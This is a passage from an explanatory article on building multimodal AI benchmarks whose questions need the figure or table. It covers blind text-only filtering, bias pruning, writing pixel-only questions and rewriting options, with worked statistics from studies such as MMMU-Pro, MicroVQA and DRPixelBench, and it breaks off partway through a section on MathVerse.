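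We can get an idea of how much of the removal was luck by checking whether the models succeeded on the same questions. On MMMU-Pro, the three models answered 829, 858 and 772 questions correctly when blind. If their successes had been independent, about 15% of the questions would have remained, but 25% did. We would expect this overlap if many questions have shortcuts that all three models can use. The overlap was smaller on MedXpertQA-MM, where 26% remained instead of 18%. On MicroVQA, 23% remained, close to the 21% expected from independent successes, so one model's success did little to predict another's. B-Clean therefore probably removed many MicroVQA questions because of lucky guesses or clues that only one model used.

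### How a filtered score can fall below chance

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is strange for a model that had the images. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives a random baseline of 22.0% for the full benchmark. At that rate, guessing would get about 53 of the 240 remaining questions right, and would get 37 or fewer, as GPT-5.1 did, less than 1% of the time. The evidence that GPT-5.1 did worse than chance is weaker if the filter mostly kept questions with five options, since chance would then be 20% and guessing would score this low about 4% of the time. The other two models scored 22.1% and 23.2%, about what guessing would produce.

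Keeping only the questions that a model got wrong without the image can cause this. Suppose the model tends to pick the most plausible option when it can't see the image. The filter removes the questions where that option is correct and keeps those where it is wrong. If the model then sees the microscope image but can't interpret it, it may fall back on the same option, which is now always wrong.

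Let r be the fraction of items on which the image doesn't help and the model repeats its wrong blind answer. If it guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is (1 − r) × c, where c is chance. With c at 22%, repeating the blind answer on 30% of the items would be enough to give a score of 15.4%. If the model read some images correctly, it must have repeated its wrong answers more often on the other items.

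The low scores don't mean that the models made little use of the images in MicroVQA, because B-Clean deleted many of the questions on which the images helped Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 most. It removed 802 questions that at least one model had answered blind. Gemini-3-Pro had answered 335 of these blind and failed the other 467. The published scores imply that it answered at least 326 of those 467 (70%) correctly with the images, compared with 23% of the questions that B-Clean kept. GPT-5.1 must have answered at least 43% of the deleted questions that it had failed blind, compared with 15% of those kept.

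The remaining questions may also be harder or faulty. An item with an incorrect reference answer usually passes a text-only filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 3% of MicroVQA's original questions had this fault and all of them survived, they would make up 13% of the cleaned set. Yuan and colleagues found 695 items in their pool that none of 12 VLMs answered correctly with the image, and a manual check found defects in 27.8% of them. They therefore searched for faulty items after applying their text-only filter, and removed another 1,569.

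The filter also keeps questions that are hard for reasons unrelated to the image. In See2Think's robot manipulation category, four VLMs scored 1% or 2% when they reasoned directly from the image. Yan and colleagues explain that the answer must be the exact next command, so a model that describes the scene or gives a multi-step plan gets no credit. Text-only models would fail such questions whether or not the image was necessary.

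Refusals can also push a score below chance, as may have happened with MMStar. The eight language models used to filter its questions all scored below the random baseline of 24.6% on the final set, and GPT4-Turbo scored only 12.2%. Another 14 language models that took no part in the filtering averaged about 20%, close to the 19% average of the eight that did, so selection seems unlikely to be the main cause. MMStar's designers suspect refusals, which is consistent with the smallest model having the highest score.

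This affects MMStar's measure of leaked test questions, which subtracts the original language model's score from the VLM's blind score. Monkey-Chat has the highest measured leakage of the VLMs tested, at 17.6 points, but its blind score was only 24.8%, about the same as chance. The difference is large because its original language model, Qwen-7B, scored 7.2%. Monkey-Chat may simply have chosen an option more often than Qwen-7B did.

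### Pruning by how predictable the answer is

A filter can use the per-item bias score from the stress test instead of counting correct blind answers. Brown and colleagues call their version Iterative Bias Pruning (IBP). The designer sets the number of questions to remove in total, the number to remove in each round, and a bias score low enough to accept. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate a bias score for every remaining question.
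2. Stop if the highest score is at or below the acceptable level.
3. Otherwise, remove the questions with the highest scores and start again, unless the total has been reached.

The designer needs to recalculate the scores because each removal changes which answers are common. Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, with 55 answers of "2", 25 of "3" and 20 of other numbers. Always answering "2" scores 55%. If the designer deletes all the "2" questions at once, always answering "3" scores 25 out of 45, or 56%, so the test is just as predictable as before. Removing a few at a time lets the designer stop when the two answers are about equally common. IBP follows AFLite, an earlier filtering method whose developers found that repeated rounds worked better than a single pass.

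Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which they made with hand-written filters instead of IBP. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions because their answers were predictable from statistics of the benchmark. For example, a question might ask for the size of an object that is close to the average for its category. For the video model that had trained on similar questions, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Its visual gain therefore rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

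Deleting predictable questions should lower the blind score somewhat, so Brown and colleagues also compared the visual gain with the gain after deleting the same number of questions at random. Random deletion doesn't change the expected gain, and repeating it shows how much the gain varies by chance.

| How questions were removed | Share removed | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 |
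| IBP, ranked within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Random | 19.5% | 12.2 |
| IBP, same share of each question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| IBP, hand-set share of each question type | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |

In ten random deletions at the 54% rate, the gain averaged 12.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the 16.7 from the hand-written filters is well outside the range expected by chance. IBP with the same share of each question type kept the mix of questions nearly constant and still raised the gain, so a change in the mix can't be the whole explanation.

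The version of IBP that ranked questions within each answer format shows why the comparison is necessary. As it removed more questions, the average bias score of the remaining ones fell steadily, but after 1,000 removals the visual gain was no higher than before. A designer who looked only at the bias scores would have concluded that the benchmark had improved, even though the average falls almost automatically when the procedure deletes the highest-scoring questions.

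The benefit of VSI-Bench-Debiased also depends on the model. Among the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested, the visual gain rose most for the two with the highest original blind scores, by 6.8 and 4.3 points. For the other five, the change ranged from a rise of 2.2 points to a fall of 0.5. This is reasonable, since removing predictable questions makes little difference to a model that hasn't learned to predict them. The fine-tuned model still scores 32.0 blind on the debiased questions, well above the 20.3 it scored on them before fine-tuning, so many of the patterns it learned still work.

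On MMMU, pruning had no clear effect. Brown and colleagues ranked the 847 multiple-choice questions by how much fine-tuning had raised their scores and removed 100. The visual gain of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but it ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 across 1,000 random deletions of 100 questions.

Brown and colleagues expected this result, because they had found few learnable patterns in MMMU with the stress test. Their ranking subtracts the model's prior knowledge, so it isn't designed to find questions that a model can answer from general knowledge, which seem to be MMMU's main problem. The experiment is also a weak test of pruning, since the same model's visual gain hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either. A filter based on blind answers would suit a benchmark like MMMU better.

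### Objections to filtering

A smaller benchmark measures less precisely. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three points on MicroVQA's original 1,042 questions and over six on the 240 that B-Clean kept. Yuan and colleagues reply that a smaller set can still rank models well and costs less to run. MMGist kept 7,262 of 23,250 items after all its filters, and the rankings of 27 models on the full and reduced sets correlated at 0.98. But the models' scores on the full set ranged from about 40% to 77%, and models that far apart are unlikely to change order. The order of models with similar scores is less stable. GPT-5, for example, fell from fifth place to eighth.

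Given the high correlation, filtering may be unnecessary for a rough ranking. It matters more when a developer wants to claim a particular level of skill, since the average score was 20 points lower on MMGist than on the full set. We can't attribute that drop to text-only shortcuts alone, because it reflects all three of MMGist's filters, including one that removed questions nearly every model could answer with the image.

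Another objection is that the quality of a filtered set depends on the models used to filter it. MMMU-Pro's designers had removed questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the rest without the images. Asadi and colleagues argue that new benchmarks don't solve this, because public questions end up in the training data of later models. They propose filtering again for each comparison, using the models being compared. They warn that the resulting scores aren't absolute and can't be compared with those of models that weren't used in the filtering. Such a model would have an unfair advantage, because the questions it guessed correctly without the images would still be in the set.

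Repeated filtering also makes progress hard to track, because the questions change with each comparison. If one correct answer is enough to remove a question, adding models soon removes most of the benchmark through lucky guesses. With four options and ten models guessing independently, only about 6% of the questions that truly require the figure or table would remain. A rule based on average accuracy over many attempts would allow more models, and publishing the text-only results for each question would let later evaluators apply their own threshold to the same set.

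Filtering also changes what a benchmark covers. VSI-Bench-Debiased lost 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues present it as a separate test rather than a replacement. MMGist kept 96% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but only 16% of MMMU. A designer can limit the change by removing the same share of every question type, as one version of IBP did, though this leaves some predictable questions in the worst categories.

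A model's correct answer without the image also doesn't prove that a question is bad. Burgess and colleagues note that language biases can help a model even on questions that are about the image. If a chart shows that ice cream sales peaked in July, a question about the peak is a fair test of chart reading for someone who knows nothing about ice cream. Deleting all such questions leaves a set in which the expected answer is usually wrong, and that set is no more typical of real charts than one in which the expected answer is always right.

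That imbalance can itself become a shortcut. B-Clean keeps only items that three known models answered incorrectly in a blind test. If those models chose three different options out of four, the remaining option must be correct. Even if they all chose the same one, ruling it out raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. A model would have to learn this pattern to benefit, perhaps from other questions filtered the same way, and a blind test with the original three models wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns in the answers and that they didn't repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased. They recommend repeating it before releasing any refined version.

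## Writing questions whose answer appears only in the figure or table

Filtering can only select from a benchmark's existing questions. If most of them can be answered from text alone, few will be left, so some designers try from the start to write questions that can be answered only from the image. Scientific figures make this difficult because a paper's caption and body text often repeat what its figures show. The designer has to decide which text the model will receive, choose a fact that this text leaves out, and check that the model can't get the answer any other way.

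### What the question writers must avoid

Laurent and colleagues released LABBench2 in February 2026. It includes 101 questions about figures (FigQA2) and 100 about tables (TableQA2). Either the benchmark team or the question writer chooses the paper, figure or table that each question starts from. The writers are contracted experts who have, or are working toward, a PhD in biology or a related field. They write open-ended questions, so there are no answer options that could give the answer away.

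Laurent and colleagues required that neither the main text nor any other publication answer a figure question, and that no other source contradict the answer. Contracted and in-house experts then reviewed every question over several rounds. They checked that each question met the same requirements, that its answer was correct, and that it contained enough information to find the right paper when the model has to search for it.

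The rule is sensible, but it is unclear how it applies to captions. Laurent and colleagues' example contrasts the figure with the main text, and a writer could reasonably treat the caption as part of the figure. A question answerable from the caption would then satisfy the rule. The requirement about other publications is also hard to check, because a reviewer can't read everything else that might report the same number.

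### Image, paper and retrieval versions

Every FigQA2 and TableQA2 question comes in three versions, and each gives the answer more places to leak from than the one before.

| Version | What the model receives | What the model has to do | Where the answer could leak from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The question and an image of the figure or table | Read the image | The question and the model's memory |
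| Paper | The question and a PDF of the whole paper | Find the right figure or table and read it | Also the caption and the main text |
| Retrieval | The question alone | Find the paper, then the figure or table, and read it | Also any other document the model finds |

Edison Scientific, the company behind LABBench2, keeps a public leaderboard. Its *Benchmarks* page says the leaderboard was last updated in March 2026, so it lacks the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.2 has the highest listed score on every version of FigQA2, with 66.3% with the image, 64.4% with the paper and 42.6% with retrieval. On TableQA2, Claude Opus 4.5 leads the image version with 95.0%, and GPT-5.2 Pro leads the retrieval version with 70.0%.

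These are best results, and a typical run may score lower. In a June 2026 re-run of Laurent and colleagues' image version, included in the UK government's Inspect evaluation library, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on FigQA2 without tools, with a standard error of 5 points. The original score without tools was 56.4%. The leaderboard's 66.3% probably comes from a run with tools, such as code for enlarging part of an image.

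GPT-5.2's FigQA2 scores on the image and paper versions differ by only two questions. The difference may be small because the model easily finds the right figure in a paper, or because the paper's text reveals some answers and those gains offset losses from reading the wrong figure. A designer could distinguish these explanations by rerunning the paper version with the figure cut out of the PDF and everything else unchanged. Any question the model still answers reliably can be answered without the figure.

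In the retrieval version of LABBench2, a model without search tools receives only the question, which amounts to a blind test. The paper's main text doesn't report a blind test as a check on the questions. Laurent and colleagues plot scores for models without tools to show how much tools help, but a designer could also use those scores to look for questions that models answer from memory.

### Searching the caption and the paper for the answer

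Instructions alone don't guarantee a question that can be answered only from the image, even when the question writer sees nothing else. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, compared questions written from captions with questions written from images. Their study was about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches documents and gives the best matches to a model to use in its answer.

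One of their collections contained 1,000 pages from scientific articles in the PubLayNet dataset. GPT-4o wrote a short caption for each figure and table. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote 35 questions from these captions and 35 from the images. The table shows the results for four inexpensive models.

| | Written from captions | Written from images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer appears in GPT-4o's caption | 25 of 34 | 0 of 35 |
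| Reference answer is the value in one cell | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Score with text only | 14.3% to 20.0% | 0% |
| Score with images | 25.7% to 37.1% | 5.7% to 11.4% |

All four models scored zero on the questions written from images when the images were withheld. This is the desired result, but 35 questions are too few to establish that such questions can't be answered from the text alone. A system that could answer 8% of them would still get all 35 wrong about 5% of the time (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05). Testing four models doesn't raise the sample size to 140, because they all answered the same questions.

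Jonah and colleagues also told the models to answer only from the supplied evidence and otherwise abstain. The models might therefore have scored above zero if they had been allowed to guess. Refusals can lower scores in a blind test in the same way.

The scores with images are equally hard to interpret. They correspond to between two and four correct answers, and the system gave the model only the top search result, which was the right figure or table for about eight of the 35 questions. If the models needed the right image to answer, they read it correctly between a quarter and a half of the time. Supplying the image directly, as LABBench2's image version does, would have measured reading without depending on the search.

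The two sets also differ in difficulty. Questions written from images mostly ask for one exact value, while those written from captions have answers that are twice as long on average and rarely a single value. According to Jonah and colleagues, the text-only models received passages from the pages, not GPT-4o's captions. These models' higher score on the caption questions may therefore come partly from broader questions that the page text also answers.

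This difference in difficulty makes visual gain misleading here. Averaged over the four models, images added 12 points on the questions written from captions and fewer than 9 on those written from images, so ranking the sets by visual gain would favor the caption questions, which leak. The mirage score ranks the sets correctly, at about 60% for the caption questions and zero for the image questions.

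### When an image-based question still leaks

Jonah and colleagues took their other collection of figures from SPIQA, a dataset of questions about computer science papers. They used 100 papers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 again wrote 35 questions from the images. A program then searched for each reference answer in the caption and in the paper text that the system could retrieve.

Nine of the 35 questions failed because their answers also appeared in the text, five in the caption and four elsewhere in the paper. If Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the image, it had no way to avoid these leaks. The question writer therefore needs to read the text too, or someone has to check the questions against it afterwards.

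The 26 questions that passed still allowed shortcuts. Each model answered two or three questions correctly without images, and between zero and two with images. Jonah and colleagues think the correct answers without images came from prior knowledge, which is plausible because many language models have trained on public computer science papers. Some could also have come from the text, because a search for the answer can miss a paraphrase, a number in different units, or a result the reader can calculate from two other numbers.

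The amount of text matters too. PubLayNet documents are single pages, while SPIQA documents are whole papers. A number from a chart could be missing from the text on the chart's page but appear in the article's abstract or conclusion. The PubLayNet questions therefore had an easier check to pass, and some might fail if the system had the rest of each article. A designer should search exactly the text the model will have, and repeat the search if that text changes.

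### Testing with and without the evidence

A model can find leaks that a search for the answer misses, because it can paraphrase and calculate. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models this way in *DR PIXEL* to build DRPixelBench, a benchmark with 500 questions and about 99,000 papers, mostly on AI, totaling more than a million pages. A model has to search the papers repeatedly to find the page with the answer.

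Hu and colleagues first look for facts that the text leaves out. They give Gemini-3.5-Flash a figure, its caption and the nearby text, and ask it to list four to ten facts visible in the figure, preferably ones that neither the caption nor the nearby text states. The model also marks whether either one already states each fact. Hu and colleagues then add facts from across the paper to the abstract and ask the model to write a question from this expanded abstract alone. They want the question to reflect what a curious reader would ask, instead of describing a figure the writer can see. The model then finds the evidence in the full paper and writes a short answer.

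The drafts go through 14 filters. For each filter, the table gives the percentage of all drafts left after it and the percentage of the drafts reaching it that passed.

| Filter | Requirement | Drafts left | Passed this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coined names | The question doesn't name the paper's own product or benchmark | 99.07% | 99% |
| Self-contained reference | It has no phrases such as "the figure above" | 97.17% | 98% |
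| Internal codes | It has no labels that make sense only inside the paper | 96.95% | 99.8% |
| Single focus | It asks for exactly one answer | 86.15% | 89% |
| Answer shape | The answer fits the type of question | 85.43% | 99% |
| Abstract-anchored | A reader of the original abstract might plausibly ask it | 26.79% | 31% |
| Phrasing | The wording can sound natural | 24.79% | 93% |
| Evidence sufficiency | A solver with the evidence answers correctly | 22.06% | 89% |
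| On-concern | The answer is informative about what the reader wanted to know | 21.90% | 99% |
| Not memorized | A solver without tools fails | 14.91% | 68% |
| Not guessable | Common expectations in the field don't predict the answer | 3.35% | 22% |
| Not on the web | A web-search agent fails within four calls | 3.35% | 100% |
| Modality necessity | For figures and tables, a text-only solver fails after four rounds of searching the body text | 2.82% | 84% |
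| Modality sufficiency | For questions labeled as text, the same solver succeeds | 2.33% | 83% |

The evidence sufficiency and modality necessity filters directly test the two requirements of a good item. The memory filter catches questions that the solver can answer without any documents, which the text check alone could miss. Nearly a third of the questions that reached the memory filter were of this kind.

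Among the shortcut filters, the one for guessable answers removes the most questions. Readers of AI papers expect more data to help, the proposed method to perform best, and removing a component to hurt performance. Hu and colleagues reject questions whose answers match these expectations, which removes more than three-quarters of the questions that reach this filter. This prevents easy guesses but also favors surprising results, so a model could learn to choose the unexpected answer. The same could happen on a benchmark that has removed every question a model answered without seeing the figure or table.

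Leaks through the body text were probably more common than the 84% pass rate for modality necessity suggests, because the filter applied only to figure and table questions, which make up 47% of the finished benchmark. If their share was about the same among all the questions that survived the filters, the text-only solver answered roughly a third of the figure and table questions it tried.

The solver also had only four rounds of searching, while agents taking the finished test may search up to 20 times. With text alone, GPT-5.4 averaged more than 12 searches per question. A question whose answer takes eight searches to find in the text could therefore pass the filter, and agents could still find that answer in the text during the test.

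Some answers appear to be available outside the intended page. In the published results, GPT-5.4, working from page images, retrieved the right page for 45.7% of the questions and answered 71.2% of those correctly. That accounts for about 33% of all questions, but its total score was 51.9%, so it must have answered about 19% of the questions correctly without retrieving the intended page. These make up more than a third of its correct answers. Some may be text questions whose answers also appear in an abstract or conclusion, and others may come from memory or a lucky guess. Separate scores for each type of question would show whether figure questions can also be answered without the intended page.

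People reviewed 1,036 of the questions that passed every filter, spending about ten minutes on each. They accepted 107 unchanged, edited 393 and rejected 536, mainly because the answer contradicted the paper, the question needed more than one page, or the answer was too open-ended to grade. The solver that received the evidence should have caught the wrong answers, but Hu and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-Flash both to write and to filter the questions. A model that misreads a chart when writing an answer may well misread it the same way when checking it.

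Using a different model for the sufficiency check would catch more of these errors. Designers should also rerun the text-only and memory checks after editing, since even a small change in wording can add a clue. Hu and colleagues don't report rerunning these checks on the 393 edited questions.

### Tables need a separate rule

DRPixelBench has 102 questions about figures and 135 about tables, but only the figure questions test whether a model can get information from pixels that is missing from the text. Hu and colleagues converted every paper into text to compare with its page images. The conversion kept tables as HTML and equations as LaTeX, but replaced each figure with its caption. A text-only model could in principle read any table. The table questions, the 216 text questions and the 47 equation questions are therefore answerable from text, and they make up almost 80% of the benchmark.

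The necessity filter doesn't conflict with this, because it tests whether a text-only solver can answer from the body text, which excluded the HTML tables. If the tables had been included, the solver could often have found the answers to table questions in them.

GPT-5.4 still did better on table questions with page images than with the converted text. Its overall scores were 51.9% with images and 43.5% with text. This doesn't show that the tables can be read only from images, because the conversion can misplace a number, and the text system returned 256-word passages, which could separate part of a table from its headings. Searching by image may also find the right page more easily. A better conversion might remove much of the gap for tables, but if a conversion keeps only a figure's caption, any value missing from the caption is lost.

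In the PubLayNet experiment, two-thirds of the questions written from images ask for the value in a single table cell. The system had also run text recognition on the tables, so some of those values should have been available as text. The models may have scored zero because the text recognition garbled the tables, because the search returned the wrong passages, or because the models abstained. In any of these cases, better software could let a text-only system answer questions that seemed to require the image.

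TableQA2 has the same issue with paper PDFs. Many AI systems extract a PDF's text as well as processing its pages as images, so a model may read a table's numbers without using the image. That is acceptable in a test of table reasoning, but a test of image reading has to withhold the PDF's text layer and any spreadsheet published with the paper, or ask about something that neither preserves.

### Asking a model to write the questions

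Writing questions by hand is slow, so some researchers have a language model write them in bulk. For *SCIMDR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to produce about 300,000 question-answer pairs from roughly 20,000 scientific papers, mainly as training data. They classify about 47,000 of the questions as using only text, 125,000 as using only a figure or table, and 132,000 as using both.

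For the combined questions, GPT-5.1 first reads a passage without the figure and extracts its main claims. It then receives the figure and caption and records whether the figure provides direct evidence for each claim. If it does, the model writes a question about that claim. The instructions require that a reader need all three of the image, the caption and the passage to answer, and that the question not use words such as "figure" and "table".

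When a question is written from a claim in the passage, the passage often contains the answer. One published example, about a chart of correlations between motion sensors, asks how the low correlation between sensors implies that each provides unique information. The low correlation is stated in the question, and the passage explains that low correlation means little redundancy, so a reader could write most of the reference answer without seeing the chart.

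Chen and colleagues reviewed 300 sampled questions and found every answer factually correct. They checked accuracy and whether each question related properly to its source, but these checks wouldn't reveal whether the passage alone was enough to answer it. Testing whether questions follow the instruction would take three more runs, one without the image, one without the caption and one without the passage. A question follows the instruction only if a capable solver fails in all three runs and succeeds when given the image, caption and passage together.

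The figure-only questions have a different weakness, which is that some may be answerable without the figure. Their instructions require that a reader can answer from the visual information alone, but don't forbid questions that the caption also answers, and GPT-5.1 sees the caption while writing. For the kiosk chart, "How many tubs did the kiosk sell in September?" would satisfy the instructions even if the caption gave the number.

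Chen and colleagues also had three graduate students write SciMDR-Eval, a separate test of 907 questions that combine text and visual evidence. One student wrote each question and the other two verified it. When Chen and colleagues varied how much surrounding material a model received, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.9% with only the relevant figure and text, 19.8% with some irrelevant material added, and 12.8% with the whole paper. Extra material made the task harder. All three conditions included the images, and Chen and colleagues don't report a run without them, so the results can't show how many of the questions need their figures.

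### Choosing what to ask about

Some kinds of question are more likely than others to have their answers in the figure. *Multimodal QUD* (Wu, Rudman and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a figure prompts a reader to ask. GPT-4o wrote the dataset's 1,250 questions about 243 figures from 56 papers, and the papers' own authors judged 708 of the questions. They considered the figure useful for 88% of those, but thought the figure and caption were enough to answer only 49%.

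Wu and colleagues found that questions that compare two things or ask how much something changed were more likely to be answerable from the figure, while questions about causes, consequences, methods and concepts more often needed the text. For example, a chart can show that ice cream sales fell in September, but usually only the text can explain why. Wu and colleagues were looking for questions that the text answers, but their finding is also useful for writing pixel-only items, which are the opposite.

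Even experts find it hard to judge whether a figure contains the answer to a question. For 40 questions, Wu and colleagues asked two authors of the same paper whether the figure and caption were enough to answer them. The two agreed on 67.5%, compared with 50% expected by chance, and on 95% after discussing the guidelines. A designer who relies on reviewers should therefore have them work through examples together first. GPT-5-mini's judgments matched the authors' on 70%.

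Wu and colleagues also measured how much a figure helps a model predict a question. They call this visual information gain:

Gain = L_text(Q) − L_image(Q)

Relative gain = (L_text(Q) − L_image(Q)) / L_image(Q)

Q is the question, and L is the model's average loss per token on it, which is lower when the question's words are easier to predict. For both losses, the model has the paper's title and abstract and the figure's caption. For L_image, it also has the figure. If the loss is 1.6 without the figure and 1.0 with it, the gain is 0.6 and the relative gain is 0.60.

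That was also the average relative gain for Qwen3.5-9B before training. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on their questions, the average rose to 0.94 on 51 held-out questions. Such a rise can come partly from a smaller denominator. If training lowered the losses in the example from 1.6 and 1.0 to 1.2 and 0.6, the gain would still be 0.6 but the relative gain would be 1.00.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the figure with another from the same paper. Before training, the wrong figure made the question easier to predict than no figure did, so the model benefited from having any figure at all. After training, the wrong figure made the question harder to predict in 71% of 38 cases, up from 11%.

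For a benchmark designer, the main limitation is that the measure is about predicting the question. "Why did sales fall in September?" is easy to predict from a chart with a sharp drop in September, but the chart doesn't contain the answer. A more relevant version would measure how much the figure helps to predict the reference answer:

Answer gain = log P(answer | question, text, figure) − log P(answer | question, text)

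Suppose the figure raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.02 to 0.80. The answer gain is then log(40), or about 3.7. If the caption already contains the answer, the probability might rise only from 0.75 to 0.80, for a gain of less than 0.1. Hu and colleagues use almost the same calculation to train their search agent, giving more weight to searches whose results raise the probability of the correct answer.

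The answer gain can reveal a partial leak that a pass-or-fail test would miss, since a solver may fail even when the text makes the answer much more likely. Measuring it requires a model that provides probabilities, and it works best for short answers that people would word in only one way. A low gain can also mean that the model reads the figure badly, so the designer should check that the answer's probability is high when the model has the figure.

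### Rewriting a leaking question

Suppose the kiosk's bar chart appears in a short report. Its caption is "Monthly ice cream sales, which fell to 400 tubs in September", and the text gives the peak as 1,200 tubs in July. A designer starts with the question "How many tubs did the kiosk sell in September?" and tries to revise it so that its answer appears only in the chart.

| Draft question | Answer | Problem |
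|---|---|---|
| How many tubs did the kiosk sell in September? | 400 | The caption gives the answer. |
| How many more tubs did it sell in July than in September? | 800 | The number 800 isn't in the text, but a model can subtract 400 from 1,200. |
| Which month had the second-highest sales? | August | The text doesn't say, but August is an easy guess. |
| Why did sales fall in September? | Schools reopened | The chart doesn't show the reason. |
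| How many tubs did it sell in May, to the nearest 50? | 650 | None found |

The rewritten question is about a bar that the text doesn't mention, so the caption can stay as it is. Removing the number from the caption would also fix the original question, but the report would then differ from the one people read.

The designer then checks whether the chart is enough to answer the question. It has a gridline every 100 tubs, and the bar for May ends halfway between 600 and 700, so a careful reader can read the value as 650. If the bar ended near 625, two readers could round the value differently, and the designer should choose another month.

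To check that the chart is necessary, the designer searches the report for 650 and for any numbers from which a reader could calculate it, such as a total for the year alongside sales for the other 11 months. A text-only model then receives the whole report without the chart and answers the question in several separate tries. It might guess a multiple of 50 between 400 and 1,000, which would be right about one time in 13, so the designer rejects the item if the model answers 650 repeatedly, but not if it does so only once. Another model receives the chart and should answer correctly.

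For a retrieval version, the question also has to name the kiosk and the year, and the designer has to check whether the data appears outside the report. If the owner has posted the monthly sales in a spreadsheet online, a model could answer without seeing the chart. The item could still be pixel-only in the image and paper versions, but the retrieval version would need a different question.

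## Rewriting the wording, the options and the answer format

When a benchmark has good pictures but its questions can be answered without them, it is often easier to keep each picture and change the text around it than to start again. The designer can add distractors, remove facts from the question or ask for a free-form answer. These repairs usually lower models' scores, but a lower score alone doesn't show that the picture now matters more, because the question may have become harder. The designer has to repeat the blind test after the repair to find out which happened.

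### How MMMU became MMMU-Pro

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, revised MMMU in three steps:

1. **Filtering.** Four open-weight language models tried each question ten times without its image, and had to choose an answer even if they said that they needed the picture. A question was out if at least three of the models got it right more than five times. Yue and colleagues sampled 1,800 of the questions that remained.
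2. **More options.** GPT-4o wrote extra distractors, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results twice, which took most questions from four options to ten. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that had little to do with their images, leaving 1,730.
3. **Question inside the image.** Annotators displayed each question with its figure on a screen and took a screenshot or photo, varying the fonts and backgrounds. The model receives this picture and no separate question text.

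The table shows how some models of the time scored at each stage.

| | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Ten options | Question in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 43.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

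Filtering lowered these models' scores by about five points, and the extra options lowered them by another nine to 14. Part of the second drop comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly. If GPT-4o could solve 53% of the four-option questions and picked at random on the rest, it would score 64.7%, or 59.0% with ten options. It actually scored 54.0% with ten, so about half of its loss came from the new distractors misleading it. Yue and colleagues also report that text-only models' scores fell significantly over the first two steps, and the lower chance of guessing correctly must account for some of that too.

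Adding answer options does little to make a question depend on its figure when a model can identify the right option from prior knowledge. One MMMU question asks which stages of infection by a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) are labeled A to E in a figure. Llama-3-70B couldn't see the figure but chose the option that listed the stages in their standard order. Adding six options with the stages in scrambled orders would leave that one just as easy to pick out.

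MMMU-Pro is now close to its ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 89% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, above the 85.4% that Yue and colleagues estimated for the best human experts. They based that estimate on experts' results on the original MMMU and didn't test anyone on the new questions. The text-only filter has also become less effective, as GPT-5.1's blind score showed.

### Putting the question inside the picture

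In the third step, a model also has to find and read the question and options in the screenshot before it can reason about the figure. A lower score could therefore come from poor text recognition, poor visual reasoning or trouble doing both at once.

Yue and colleagues tried to separate these by asking models to copy out the question and options, then measuring how close each copy was to the original:

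Accuracy = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. GPT-4o's copies were 92.3% accurate. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B copied with similar accuracy, 87.8% and 88.1%, but scored 24.0% and 38.0% on the questions, so copying ability can't explain the difference between their scores. Telling models to copy the question before answering made little difference. In a sample of 60 of GPT-4o's errors, 46% were reasoning mistakes, the largest group.

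However, the measure gives little weight to errors that matter. If a model misreads "May" as "March" in "How many tubs did the kiosk sell in May?", its 42-character copy differs from the original by three edits and is 93% accurate, but the model will answer about the wrong bar.

*VoQA* (An, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further by printing each question over the photograph, like a watermark. It converted five existing datasets into about 134,000 such test images, placing the words where they would hide as little of the scene as possible. All seven models in the main comparison scored much lower on these images than on the ordinary versions. Six were small open-weight models with at most 7 billion parameters. The seventh, the commercial model Doubao-1.5, did relatively well.

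In the basic version of the test, the models received no instructions. One picture of roadworks contained the question "Where will these things eventually be seen?" LLaVA described the construction site, two other models repeated the question, and Doubao answered "road". The two models that repeated the question had read it but did not treat it as something to answer, which is different from failing to understand the picture.

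Prompting the models to find the question and answer it raised their scores somewhat. Supplying text extracted by a separate text-recognition program helped more, but the scores stayed below those on ordinary questions. An and colleagues suggest that unrelated writing in the background still interfered. The recognition program may also have made mistakes.

Neither design removes text-only shortcuts, because a model that has read the question from the picture can use the same language prior it would use on typed text. A high score on MMMU-Pro's vision version is therefore good evidence that a model can read a screenshot, but not that it needed the figure. A blind test would keep the question in the screenshot and blank out only the figure.

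### Moving facts from the text into the diagram

Geometry problems often describe their own diagrams. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, removed this repetition in stages. They collected 2,612 high-school problems with diagrams and sorted the text of each into the question and three kinds of information. Consider this invented problem:

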